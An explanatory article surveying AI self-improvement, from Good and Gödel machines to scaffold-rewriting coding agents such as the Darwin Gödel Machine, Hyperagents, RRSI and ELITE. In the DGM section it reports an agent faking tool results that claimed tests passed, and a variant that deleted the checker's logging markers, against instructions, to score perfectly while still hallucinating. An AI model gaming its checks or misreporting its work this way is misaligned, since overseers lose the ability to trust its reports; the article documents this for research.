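# Three routes to AI self-improvement: scaffolds, automated research and changes to a model's own weights

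## What counts as AI self-improvement, and the three routes

In AI self-improvement, an artificial intelligence system helps to produce a better version of itself. The system might rewrite the software around it, do research that leads to its successor, or change the numbers that determine its own behaviour. When an improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

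The idea of AI self-improvement is about sixty years old, but most of the work on it is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% of them appeared in 2026, though its searches favoured new work. The survey argues that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play", "self-evolve") hides large differences in ambition. A model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has little in common with an agent that rewrites its own codebase, yet both are called "self-improving". In the survey's definition, "better" always means better according to some test or grader, known as a verifier. If the verifier is poor, the score can rise while the system gets no better.

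### The parts of a coding agent

A coding agent is a system that fixes bugs and writes software on request. It is built around a large language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text. The model's outputs depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers inside the network. Developers set the weights through training, in which the network works through enormous amounts of text and many graded tasks while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Using the trained model is called inference. For example, the model may read a bug report and suggest a fix, and its weights normally don't change as it does so.

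A model by itself can only write text. To fix a bug, it needs a scaffold (many papers say "harness"), everything around the model that lets it act: written instructions, tools for opening files and running code, notes from earlier sessions, and a loop that feeds the result of each step back to the model. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, and tries again if one fails.

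In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. They divide Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They separately track a temporary state, X, which includes intermediate plans and short-term working memory. X can strongly affect what the agent does next, but it usually vanishes when the task ends. They define self-improvement as a durable change to θ or Σ that the agent's own activity brings about.

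In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands reach further, but rearranging the workshop doesn't make them more dexterous. The analogy is useful, but both of these claims are assumptions. They propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold, but they have not run it.

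### From the ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea of AI self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He did not provide an algorithm, and his argument concerned machines that design other machines, which is closer to automated research than to a machine modifying itself.

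Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gave a mathematical version of the idea. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with one routine for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher.

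The test is strict because "leaving the code alone" includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes must also beat continuing to search. The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, and a real machine would also run short of time and memory. Later systems dropped the proof requirement. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrite their own code and use test results to decide which changes to keep.

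In *Re: AI*, an archived email, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself, then use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, repeating the cycle until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to build new infrastructure quickly, for example with nanotechnology.

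Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, explained what was supposed to be special about this. An AI asked to write a chess program applies its intelligence to an outside problem and does not change. But if an AI that uses algorithm X to store and retrieve memories is asked for a better algorithm, it can install the answer in its own code and take up the next problem with a changed mind. On this view, humanity's invention of farming and science was different because it changed what people knew but not their brains.

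Yudkowsky expressed the contrast with two equations. Without feedback, output depends on time, y = f(t), like a bond whose owner spends the interest every year. With feedback, the rate of growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = f(y), like a bond whose owner reinvests the interest. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations for an AI, or that recursion always leads to growth. An optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) can be applied to its own code, but it speeds up once and never improves again. EURISKO, an AI program of the early 1980s that modified its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled. Yudkowsky forecast that recursion would either stall like this or lead to explosive growth, with very little room in between. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the same debate that ordinary growth theory is full of such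 feedback loops, and that returns tend to diminish because people pick the easiest improvements first. Hanson argued that being able to write down a model of explosive growth is little evidence that such growth will happen.

### Three routes

Seed AI was supposed to read and edit its own source code. A modern language model has very little source code worth reading or editing, because its abilities lie in weights that no programmer wrote. This is largely why "recursive self-improvement" now covers at least three different processes.

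One route is scaffold improvement, in which an AI system changes the tools, prompts, memory or planning code around a model whose weights stay fixed. A coding agent might write itself a better search tool, or adopt a better way of splitting a large job into small ones, and then complete jobs it couldn't before.

Another route is research automation, in which AI systems do part or all of the work of developing the next model. Here the coding agent works inside an AI company, where it proposes network designs, tunes training settings and runs experiments. It improves the process that produces its successor, but the agent itself may not change at all.

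The third route is weight self-modification, in which a model causes lasting changes to its own weights, either by writing data it is then trained on or by editing the values directly. People discussing AI risk often mean a more demanding version, in which a model understands its own workings well enough to redesign them deliberately. That would be the closest equivalent of seed AI in a neural network. Training on self-written data does not require such understanding, so models' ability to do it is not evidence that deliberate redesign is close.

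The distinction comes with a set of claims about how the processes differ in practice:

| Process | Claimed speed | Claimed bottlenecks | Claimed visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold improvement | Fast, cheap, somewhat unpredictable | Engineering and integration | Already observable in coding agents |
| Research automation | Slower, and needs far more capital | Computing power, data, ideas, organisational overhead, time for testing | Harder to see from outside |
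| Weight self-modification, as deliberate redesign | Unknown, possibly runaway | Self-understanding; nobody knows how much ability it would take | Unknown |

These hypotheses rest mostly on reasoning about mechanisms. A survey by Ren and colleagues gives some support to the contrast between scaffolds and weights. It reports that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight updates need more computing power and alter behaviour more broadly. But this comparison concerns ordinary training, so it isn't evidence about the speed of deliberate redesign. The claims about bottlenecks have weaker support, and critics have objected that a shortage of computing power or testing time would slow scaffold improvement too.

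If the claims are even roughly right, AI could become dangerous without a runaway process. Better scaffolds alone could turn existing models into capable autonomous agents earlier than people expect, without a new training run or any new discovery about learning.

### Sorting a case

Three questions help to classify any example. Does the change affect the scaffold, the research process or the weights? Does it last beyond the task? Does it help to make the next change?

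A longer chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, makes better use of an existing ability but isn't self-improvement in the lasting sense. A coding agent that reasons for ten minutes may find a bug that it would have missed in one, but only the temporary state X has changed. *MetaRSI / RSI2* points out that revising an answer within a single episode "leaves nothing behind". The agent starts on the next bug with the same weights and the same scaffold.

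Saving a debugging tool, by contrast, improves the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues imagine an agent stuck on a flaky test, one that passes or fails unpredictably. The agent writes a short script that isolates the problem and keeps it for later rounds. The script lets the agent check fixes it couldn't check before, without changing its weights, and the improvement lasts as long as the script does. If the agent only debugs a customer's website, the script makes it a better web developer, but the script speeds up the agent's own improvement only if the agent also debugs its own tools.

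Suppose an AI system designs a training recipe, such as a better mixture of data, and a company uses it to train its next model. This is research automation rather than weight self-modification, because the system changed the training process and the new weights belong to its successor. The company can reuse the recipe. But the self-improvement loop closes only if the successor is better at AI research. A recipe that only improved translation would make little difference to the next round of research.

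The last case is a self-written weight update, in which a model writes practice problems with worked answers and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights to fit them. Chen and colleagues point out that some systems update weights during use and keep the update only for a session, so a change to the weights can be shorter-lived than a saved script. A weight update helps with the next change only if the updated model also writes better practice problems.

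Published definitions of RSI disagree most on the question about the next change. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines RSI broadly as AI aiding its own research and development, which yields systems that can aid it further, and uses "self" only in a structural sense. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modification, and use the revised system for further work and improvement. The saved script could meet these requirements.

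Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, ask for much more. They separate what a system does (its policy, h), the rules by which it learns (B), and the procedure that revises those rules (U). In a simplified form of their notation, one cycle of RSI is

(B′, U′) = U(B, h′, F)

The current procedure U takes in the learning rules B, the updated policy h′ and feedback F, and produces new rules and a new version of itself. The paper's example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder for the current submission is a temporary adjustment. A permanent instruction to run the tests changes the policy h. A new rule for choosing training examples, which favours corrected cases of missed tests, changes B. U changes only when the agent replaces its method of inventing such rules, for instance by searching over several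 candidates instead of adjusting a single one. Only this last change meets the paper's definition, provided that later cycles reuse the new method.

The strict version is useful because it isolates what could make improvement accelerate, but it is hard to satisfy. Promptbreeder evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that rewrite them, yet it still falls short because the procedure that evolves both stays fixed. As evidence that a revised procedure is beneficial, Pu and colleagues want a controlled comparison in which it produces better later updates than the old one. Chen and colleagues draw a similar line between "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed external verifier, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also changes the standard or machinery of improvement. They place nearly all of their 1,250 papers on the bounded side. It therefore seems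 more informative to ask how far a system contributes to its own next improvement than whether it deserves the label.

### Rival ways of dividing the field

The forum post *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* divides self-improvement by who does the improving rather than by what changes. In introspective self-improvement, an AI system improves its own thinking, and can observe and modify itself in ways unavailable from outside. In extrospective self-improvement, AI systems study and improve other AI systems much as human researchers do, with experiments, code and written results.

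The author cares about this distinction mainly because it affects oversight. Extrospective work passes through channels people can monitor, such as calls between programs, and its results can move between models and companies. Introspective work gives people less to monitor, and its gains might not transfer even between two copies of one model. The author also expects extrospective improvement to arrive gradually, as AI systems take over more of the research, while introspective improvement could come suddenly.

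The division between extrospective and introspective self-improvement cuts across the three routes. An agent that designs and benchmarks new scaffolds for itself counts as extrospective, as does most automated research. An agent that notices a useful habit of reasoning and resolves to remember it counts as introspective, although the note may sit in an ordinary memory file. Weight updates don't fit clearly into either category. The author would not call it recursive self-improvement when a model simply trains on games it has played against itself. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the feedback loop is real and the training data come from no outside source. Another questioned the idea of introspection within a chain of thought, pointing out that the mechanism producing each word stays the same until someone trains the model further. That objection seems right for a single task, so whether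 an improvement persists should be considered separately.

Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would instead reserve the term for what Yudkowsky described in 2008, an AI that understands the cognitive algorithm it runs on and rewrites it. If such an AI found its working memory too small, it would edit that memory directly. Lermen argues that today's models have no special insight into their own workings, so a model doing AI research may recognise that a model's memory is inadequate without knowing how to enlarge it. It would have to curate data, adjust settings and try things out, as people do.

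Lermen thinks the difference affects both speed and safety. Direct self-modification would have short feedback loops and would very likely lead to a rapid takeoff. A system that understood how its own preferences were encoded might also preserve them more easily. Automated researchers would face the alignment problem themselves each time they built a successor, and their goals could drift from one generation to the next. Another forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a similar distinction between "easy RSI", where AI researchers replace human ones, and "hard RSI", where an AI redesigns itself in some way other than changing the values of its weights.

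Lermen is right that arguments about self-transparent minds do not automatically apply to systems that experiment on black boxes, and conflating the two causes much confused debate. The link between self-rewriting and rapid takeoff is less certain. Yudkowsky's compiler and EURISKO both had direct access to the code they changed, and both stalled, so access alone is not enough. The narrow definition would also leave most current work without a name. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and thinks it might one day discover architectures transparent enough for an AI to redesign itself in the original sense.

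## How agents improve their own scaffolds

A scaffold is ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit a software project can also edit its own scaffold. It needs access to its own files, some test problems, and a rule for deciding which edits to keep.

### The improvement loop

Most systems on this route repeat five steps:

1. The agent works through a set of tasks while the system logs what it does.
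2. A language model reads the logs and proposes a change to the scaffold.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which produces a variant.
4. The variant attempts some test tasks and a verifier scores it.
5. The system keeps or discards the variant, then picks a version to work from in the next round.

Suppose a coding agent can only open whole files. Its logs show that long files use up the limited text the model can take in at once, and the agent then loses track of the bug. The model proposes a tool that displays a chosen range of lines, the agent writes it, and a test shows whether the modified agent fixes more bugs than the original.

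The change can affect any part of the scaffold. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes systems that focus on different parts. GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from completed tasks and stores them in memory, while EvoSkill builds folders of reusable skills. Meta-Harness rewrites the control code, which can determine how the agent breaks down a job and when it stops. Some newer systems can also change the search procedure they use to come up with the next proposal.

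Older self-modifying programs often needed a person to score their results. EURISKO, for example, relied heavily on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules, according to the survey by Ren and colleagues. Programming tasks usually come with automatic tests, which is one reason researchers often use coding agents for this work. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a forerunner of these agents, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which used a language model to improve a program that improved other programs.

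### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The reference design for the loop is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The DGM tests each rewrite on a coding benchmark, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof.

The researchers began with a deliberately simple agent. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed, and had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view and create files but could edit them only by overwriting the whole file. They ran the DGM separately on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of problems from real Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. For Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, while Claude still made the changes to the agent. Each run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration.

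In each iteration, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses the chosen parent. On SWE-bench, o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It then describes one general improvement in the style of a bug report, and the parent implements it in its own code like any other programming job. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself.

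The DGM doesn't simply replace a parent with a better child. It keeps an archive of every variant that still runs and can still edit code, including variants that score worse than their parents. For each agent *i* in the archive, the chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the fraction of test tasks the agent solves and nᵢ is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four working children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20% of the tasks gets about 0.05, so the search will rarely pick it but never rules it out.

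Testing happens in stages to save money. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that show basic competence attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent attempts another 140 if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.

The researchers also ran versions of the DGM with one part changed, a method known as ablation:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
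| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by hand, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model, so the DGM roughly matched it.

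Many of the changes would look familiar to a software engineer. The DGM gave itself a way to view selected lines of a file, then a way to replace an exact piece of text. It added a check that made the agent try again if its fix was empty or only altered test files. Later it began producing several solutions to a problem and asking another model to choose the best. The text-replacement tool first worked well in agent 24, which became the ancestor of many later improvements. Ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent at iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents. A search that always built on the current best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

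The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) help separate self-improvement from ordinary search. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full DGM. A fixed improver with an archive could therefore achieve most of the gain, and letting improved agents make the changes added the other 11 points. It also made the changes more reliable, with 51% of the variants still able to edit code, against 33% when the improver stayed fixed. The SWE-bench figures come from a single expensive run. On Polyglot, three runs of the DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

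One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. If all of the 51% of variants that could edit code took that test, those tests would account for roughly $14,000 of the run's cost.

The researchers saw reward hacking in a separate experiment, in which they used the DGM to fix a fault in the agent. When Claude's input became very long, it sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result, for example reporting that tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers made the scaffold log markers whenever the agent used a real tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, a checking program counted a hallucination. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding hallucinations and one for using tools throughout.

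Over 150 iterations, one variant reached 1.67 out of 2 by reducing hallucinations, for example by deleting tool results when no tool had run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the hallucinations continued but the checker could not detect them. Ranking by score alone would have put this variant first. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the program was visible.

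### Hyperagents: an editable improver

In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns logs into proposals. They designed it for a coding agent, and the agent cannot edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the program, including its own code. The archive, the parent selection rule and the scoring stay fixed in the main experiments.

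This made little difference in coding. On the 50-task Polyglot subset, hyperagents improved from 14% to 34%, a slightly smaller gain than the DGM's. The case for hyperagents is stronger in fields such as poetry, where getting better at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

The researchers tested two such fields. In one, the agent read machine-learning papers and predicted whether conferences had accepted them. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. With an editable improver, the hyperagents did about as well as a DGM that engineers had customised by hand for each field. On held-out papers, the hyperagents reached a median score of 0.71 and the customised DGM scored 0.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original DGM scored 0.0. The robot results followed the same pattern, with 0.372 for the hyperagents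 and 0.348 for the customised DGM.

The hyperagents also changed the improvement process itself. They wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes for later rounds. In one note, they recorded that the latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of submissions because an earlier correction had gone too far. In the next entry, they described a new version with clearer grounds for rejection.

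The researchers tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements by moving it to a field it had never seen, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, and one that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots achieved 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.10. This test is close to the controlled comparison that Pu and colleagues asked for in their strict definition of recursive self-improvement.

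The gain is less impressive than it looks, because part of it came from learning to submit answers in the right format. The starting grader scored zero because its format was wrong. The advantage of a transferred start also shrank with time. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with a transferred start reached 0.64 and those without one reached 0.61, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers began with a strong human-built grader, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated self-accelerating improvement.

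### RRSI: discouraging changes that only fit the benchmark

An agent that repeatedly improves itself on the same tasks may learn their quirks. Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), which Peng Xia and colleagues published in September 2026, is meant to prevent this. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data, and RRSI applies the same idea to scaffold edits.

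*递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), describes how RRSI restricts changes at two points in the loop. When the system generates a proposal, RRSI limits how many changes the proposal can contain and encourages directions that earlier rounds have not tried. Before the system keeps a change, a critic looks for signs that it exploits a particular benchmark, and a pruner removes changes that are too small, too expensive or no longer useful. For example, this process could keep a rule that makes the agent inspect error messages, but it should remove one that recognises the file names in one test set.

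虎嗅网 reports that RRSI's largest gains over the same search without regularisation were 6.0 percentage points on the tasks it was optimising and 4.3 points on five other benchmarks. It also reports that RRSI used about 30% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

In a later, less encouraging test, Zhang, Li and Wang adapted RRSI for an agent that improves while it works through a sequence of tasks. The adapted version beat an unchanged agent by only half a percentage point on average across four settings. It had to learn from a few recent tasks, while the original used a fixed collection, so the test does not refute the original result. It suggests that RRSI needs a good set of tasks to learn from.

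### ELITE: merging variants without scoring them

Explore-then-Integrate (ELITE), the method in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), removes the benchmark from the self-improvement loop. Because each variant of the agent is a readable program, a model can inspect its code and judge what is worth keeping without first running it on dozens of tasks.

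In each generation, ELITE examines the current agent's code and lists seven weaknesses, each with a proposed remedy. It implements each remedy in a separate copy of that agent. Simple automatic checks then reject any copy that fails to compile or lacks a required function. The model compares the remaining copies, looking for mechanisms that complement each other, overlap, conflict, are needlessly complicated or are half finished. It then combines a compatible selection of these mechanisms into one new agent, which replaces the current one only if it passes a stricter set of checks.

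In one case, one copy of the agent had gained the ability to read a command's complete output, and another the ability to report whether the command succeeded. ELITE put both abilities into the next agent, whereas a search that kept only the best copy would have lost one of them.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. All three improved the same starting agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores are averages over three runs:

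| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The SWE-bench Pro column is unfair to ELITE because the DGM and HGM used its tasks to guide their search, while ELITE had no access to the results. It also covers only 60 tasks, and ELITE trails the DGM by less than one task. The other two columns are fairer because none of the systems trained on those benchmarks, and ELITE did best on both. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind the DGM on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0%) but again led on the other two.

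ELITE still depends on verification, though of a less resource-intensive kind. When the researchers removed the automatic checks, the average score across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks establish that a program works, but not whether it has become better at programming, and in one run two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse. Most of the improvement in that run came from the first accepted update, which raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four together added five points.

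### The cost of testing variants

Testing *M* variants on *N* tasks takes *M* × *N* task attempts. The DGM made 810 attempts in the comparison above and HGM made 800. Reducing *N* saves money but makes the scores less reliable. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 independent tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Many real improvements are smaller than that, and halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

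Zhang, Li and Wang measured how much of an agent's total bill goes on improvement. They define the "RSI Tax" as the tokens that a system spends on trying to improve itself, including attempts that it later discards. The full cost is then

N_total = N_task + N_RSI

where N_task covers the actual work. They gave six methods the same sequences of tasks, using two models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) and two benchmarks. There were 105 software repository tasks and 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Each task counted towards the score before the agent could learn from it.

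One method was a simple baseline. After every four tasks, the model looked at recent failures and revised a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the agent then read before each new task. There were no competing variants and no tests of the new note. The table gives average accuracy across the four combinations of model and benchmark, along with total token use:

| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Verification's share of the RSI Tax |
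|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | – |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | none |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 billion | none |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

The simple notes matched or beat Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Those three methods always used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skill sets it already had and 182 million on the tasks. Meta-Harness used 53% of its improvement tokens on variants that the agent never used in a later task.

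These results cast serious doubt on elaborate search in short deployments, but they are weaker evidence about long ones. In the repository tests, the agent lost everything it had learned after 15 tasks, so it had little time to benefit from improvements that took a lot of compute to find. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the notes method to do the tasks, but it had used 578 million on improvement. If the saving continued and the updates stopped, it would take about 1,700 tasks to make up for those tokens. A company with millions of similar tasks could easily reach that point, although the notes method was also slightly more accurate in this setting.

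### Overfitting and transfer

Spending more on testing can make overfitting worse if the tests use the same tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues changed ELITE to score seven variants on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and keep the best one. The resulting agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest of any version they tried, but 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly worse than the starting agent. This was a single run, but the DGM showed a similar pattern in their main comparison, gaining 27 points on the benchmark it trained on and losing slightly on the other two.

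In the original DGM experiments, by contrast, improvements carried over between benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the agent that had developed on SWE-bench on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9% against 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent that had developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, rising from 20.0% to 24.5%. Differences between the models may explain part of the disagreement. In 2025 the starting agent solved a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks, so basic repairs such as a usable editing tool could help on almost any coding benchmark. The newer model solved 64% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same simple scaffold. Once a model can cope with poor tools, further gains on a benchmark may depend more on that benchmark's peculiarities.

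Held-out tests can expose this kind of overfitting, but they don't solve the problem of a weak verifier. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. A coding agent can improve against a test suite because a broken program usually fails. An agent that writes business advice has no comparable test, and if it relies on another model's ratings, it may only learn to write text that model rates highly.

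A better scaffold may also fail to help a different model. The DGM agent developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet transferred well, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent developed on Polyglot had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. That scaffold seems mostly to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues count the small gains as evidence that the improvements generalise. In such cases, a developer who switches to a new model may have to pay to run the loop again.

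## How far a better scaffold can take a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without changing its model's weights. Such gains cannot continue forever if a fixed model has a ceiling, meaning a best result that any scaffold could get from its weights. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive such a ceiling from two assumptions. The mathematics is simple, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the assumptions hold for real agents.

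### Why gains shrink under a fixed limit

Suppose an agent revises a piece of work over many rounds. Let V₀ be the quality of the first draft, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the gain in each round. After T rounds, the quality is

V_T = V₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

If quality cannot exceed some limit B, then

g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T ≤ B − V₀

The agent's total gains cannot exceed the room for improvement it had at the start, however many rounds it works. If every round brings some improvement, the gains must shrink towards zero, though not necessarily steadily. With 0.30 of room, for example, at most six rounds can bring a gain of 0.05 or more. The agent could keep gaining 0.05 every round only if the limit kept rising.

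The solutions a self-improving agent can reach with its current scaffold limit how far it can improve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge this set of solutions without changing the weights, but that the weights fix a final limit, V*(W), for every scaffold the model can build. Under these assumptions, a good rewrite can speed up improvement for a while, but the agent can pass V*(W) only if its weights or architecture change.

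As an example, take an agent that starts with a score of 0.40 and has a limit of 0.70 with its current tools. Each round closes a third of the remaining gap. After three rounds, the agent builds a new tool that raises the limit to 0.80:

| Round | Limit | Score before | Gain | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.567 | 0.044 | 0.611 |
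| 4 | 0.80 | 0.611 | 0.063 | 0.674 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.674 | 0.042 | 0.716 |

The tool more than doubles the fourth gain, from 0.030 to 0.063, and a round later the agent passes its old limit, all without any training. The gains then shrink again. If the weights fix a final limit of 0.85, more tools could bring further bursts of progress but could not take the agent past that limit. An observer who checked only for changes to the weights would miss the burst in round 4, which is why Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want safety frameworks to track scaffold changes too.

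Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues verified the algebra with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions are true. The derivation also needs a score with a maximum. No benchmark score can exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens near the top may reflect the benchmark's limit more than the model's. The speed of a program has no obvious maximum. They expect progress on open-ended measures like this to level off as well, but they don't prove it.

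Whether the weights set a final limit is less clear when the scaffold can draw on outside resources. A search engine supplies facts that are not in the weights, and a scaffold that calls a stronger model can use that model's abilities. If the scaffold can start a training run, as in SEAL, where a model writes its own training data, the weights are no longer fixed and the argument does not apply. It can also be hard to tell when a scaffold has grown. Writing a new test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it may let the agent check patches that it couldn't check before, much as a new tool would.

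### The revision experiment on SWE-bench

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested whether a coding agent's gains shrank as it repeatedly revised its own work. They gave the agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They tried two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, the agent received either no information about its last attempt, its previous patch, or the patch and a list of the tests that still failed. They ran each combination of bug report, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

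The score was the fraction of tests that the agent's code passed. The table shows the average improvement in the best score so far:

| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The derivation predicts this shape, but it could have arisen without any ceiling. The average covers all tasks, and tasks the agent has already solved add no gain. As the easy tasks are solved, the remaining ones are also harder on average. In the runs where Sonnet saw its failed tests, the number of tasks with room to improve fell from 113 to 49 out of 275. The loop also stopped as soon as an attempt passed, so the effect of further revision on those solutions is unknown. Because the scaffold never changed, the experiment could not show whether rewriting it enlarges the set of reachable solutions.

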